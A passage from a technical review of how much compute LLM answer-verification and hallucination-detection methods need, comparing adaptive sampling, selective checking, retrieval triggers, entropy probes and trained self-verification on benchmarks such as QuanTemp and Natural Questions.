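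Much of the adaptive method's reduction in compute may come from using fewer explanations overall, rather than from choosing the right claims to stop early on. Scoring only the first six explanations for every QuanTemp claim gave an F-score of about 48.7, while the adaptive version scored 49.4 with an average of 9.2 explanations. That difference of about 0.7 points could also be due to chance, since two separate runs of the full method with 15 explanations differed by 2.4 points.

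The quality of the scoring model mattered more than the stopping rule. When Prakash replaced the trained scorer with a DeepSeek model not trained for the task, the full method's F-score on QuanTemp fell to 41.5, compared with 41.0 for a plain majority vote.

The limit of 15 also turned out to be necessary. Without it, the system wrote 1,827 explanations for one claim and still didn't stop, because the scores for two verdicts stayed almost equal. There was no sign that the extra explanations helped.

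Other systems vary the type of check instead of the number of samples. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a selector for financial questions that chooses between no check, a light check with revision, and a heavier check that first solves the problem again. On six models, this selection beat giving every answer the light check, and often came close to the accuracy of the heavier check with fewer tokens. One reason is that skipping the check is often best when the answer is already correct. The gains were mainly on numerical problems, so they are weak evidence about recall.

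*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that answers from memory only if the model's probabilities are high and its reasoning is consistent. Otherwise, the system does more work, such as retrieving evidence. Search can add facts the model never stored, so it can improve answers where further sampling can't. A confident, consistent error would pass both tests and never trigger a search.

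### Paying once, in training

Training can replace some of the compute that a method would otherwise use for every answer. The semantic entropy probe is the clearest example. It needs ten samples for each training question, then saves ten on each later question compared with the sampling test. Ignoring the small amount of compute needed to fit the classifier, the probe has saved as much as its training used once it has handled as many questions as it trained on. It is somewhat less accurate than the sampling test, and the saving applies only to detection.

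VeriFY, the method in *Do I Really Know?*, trains a model to check its own answers. It keeps a training example only if the first answer is right and the revised answer is judged consistent with it, or the first answer is wrong and the revised answer is judged inconsistent with it. This filter leaves out errors that the model repeats confidently, because the model would judge the two answers consistent, so the trained model gets no examples of how to catch those errors.

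VeriFY mostly turns wrong answers into refusals. Training removes the need for separate samples, but the model still uses extra compute to write out a check each time.

Training can also add correct answers. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers rather than consistency alone, and gained about 16 points on Natural Questions. The model generated a single greedy answer, so the extra compute per question was close to zero.
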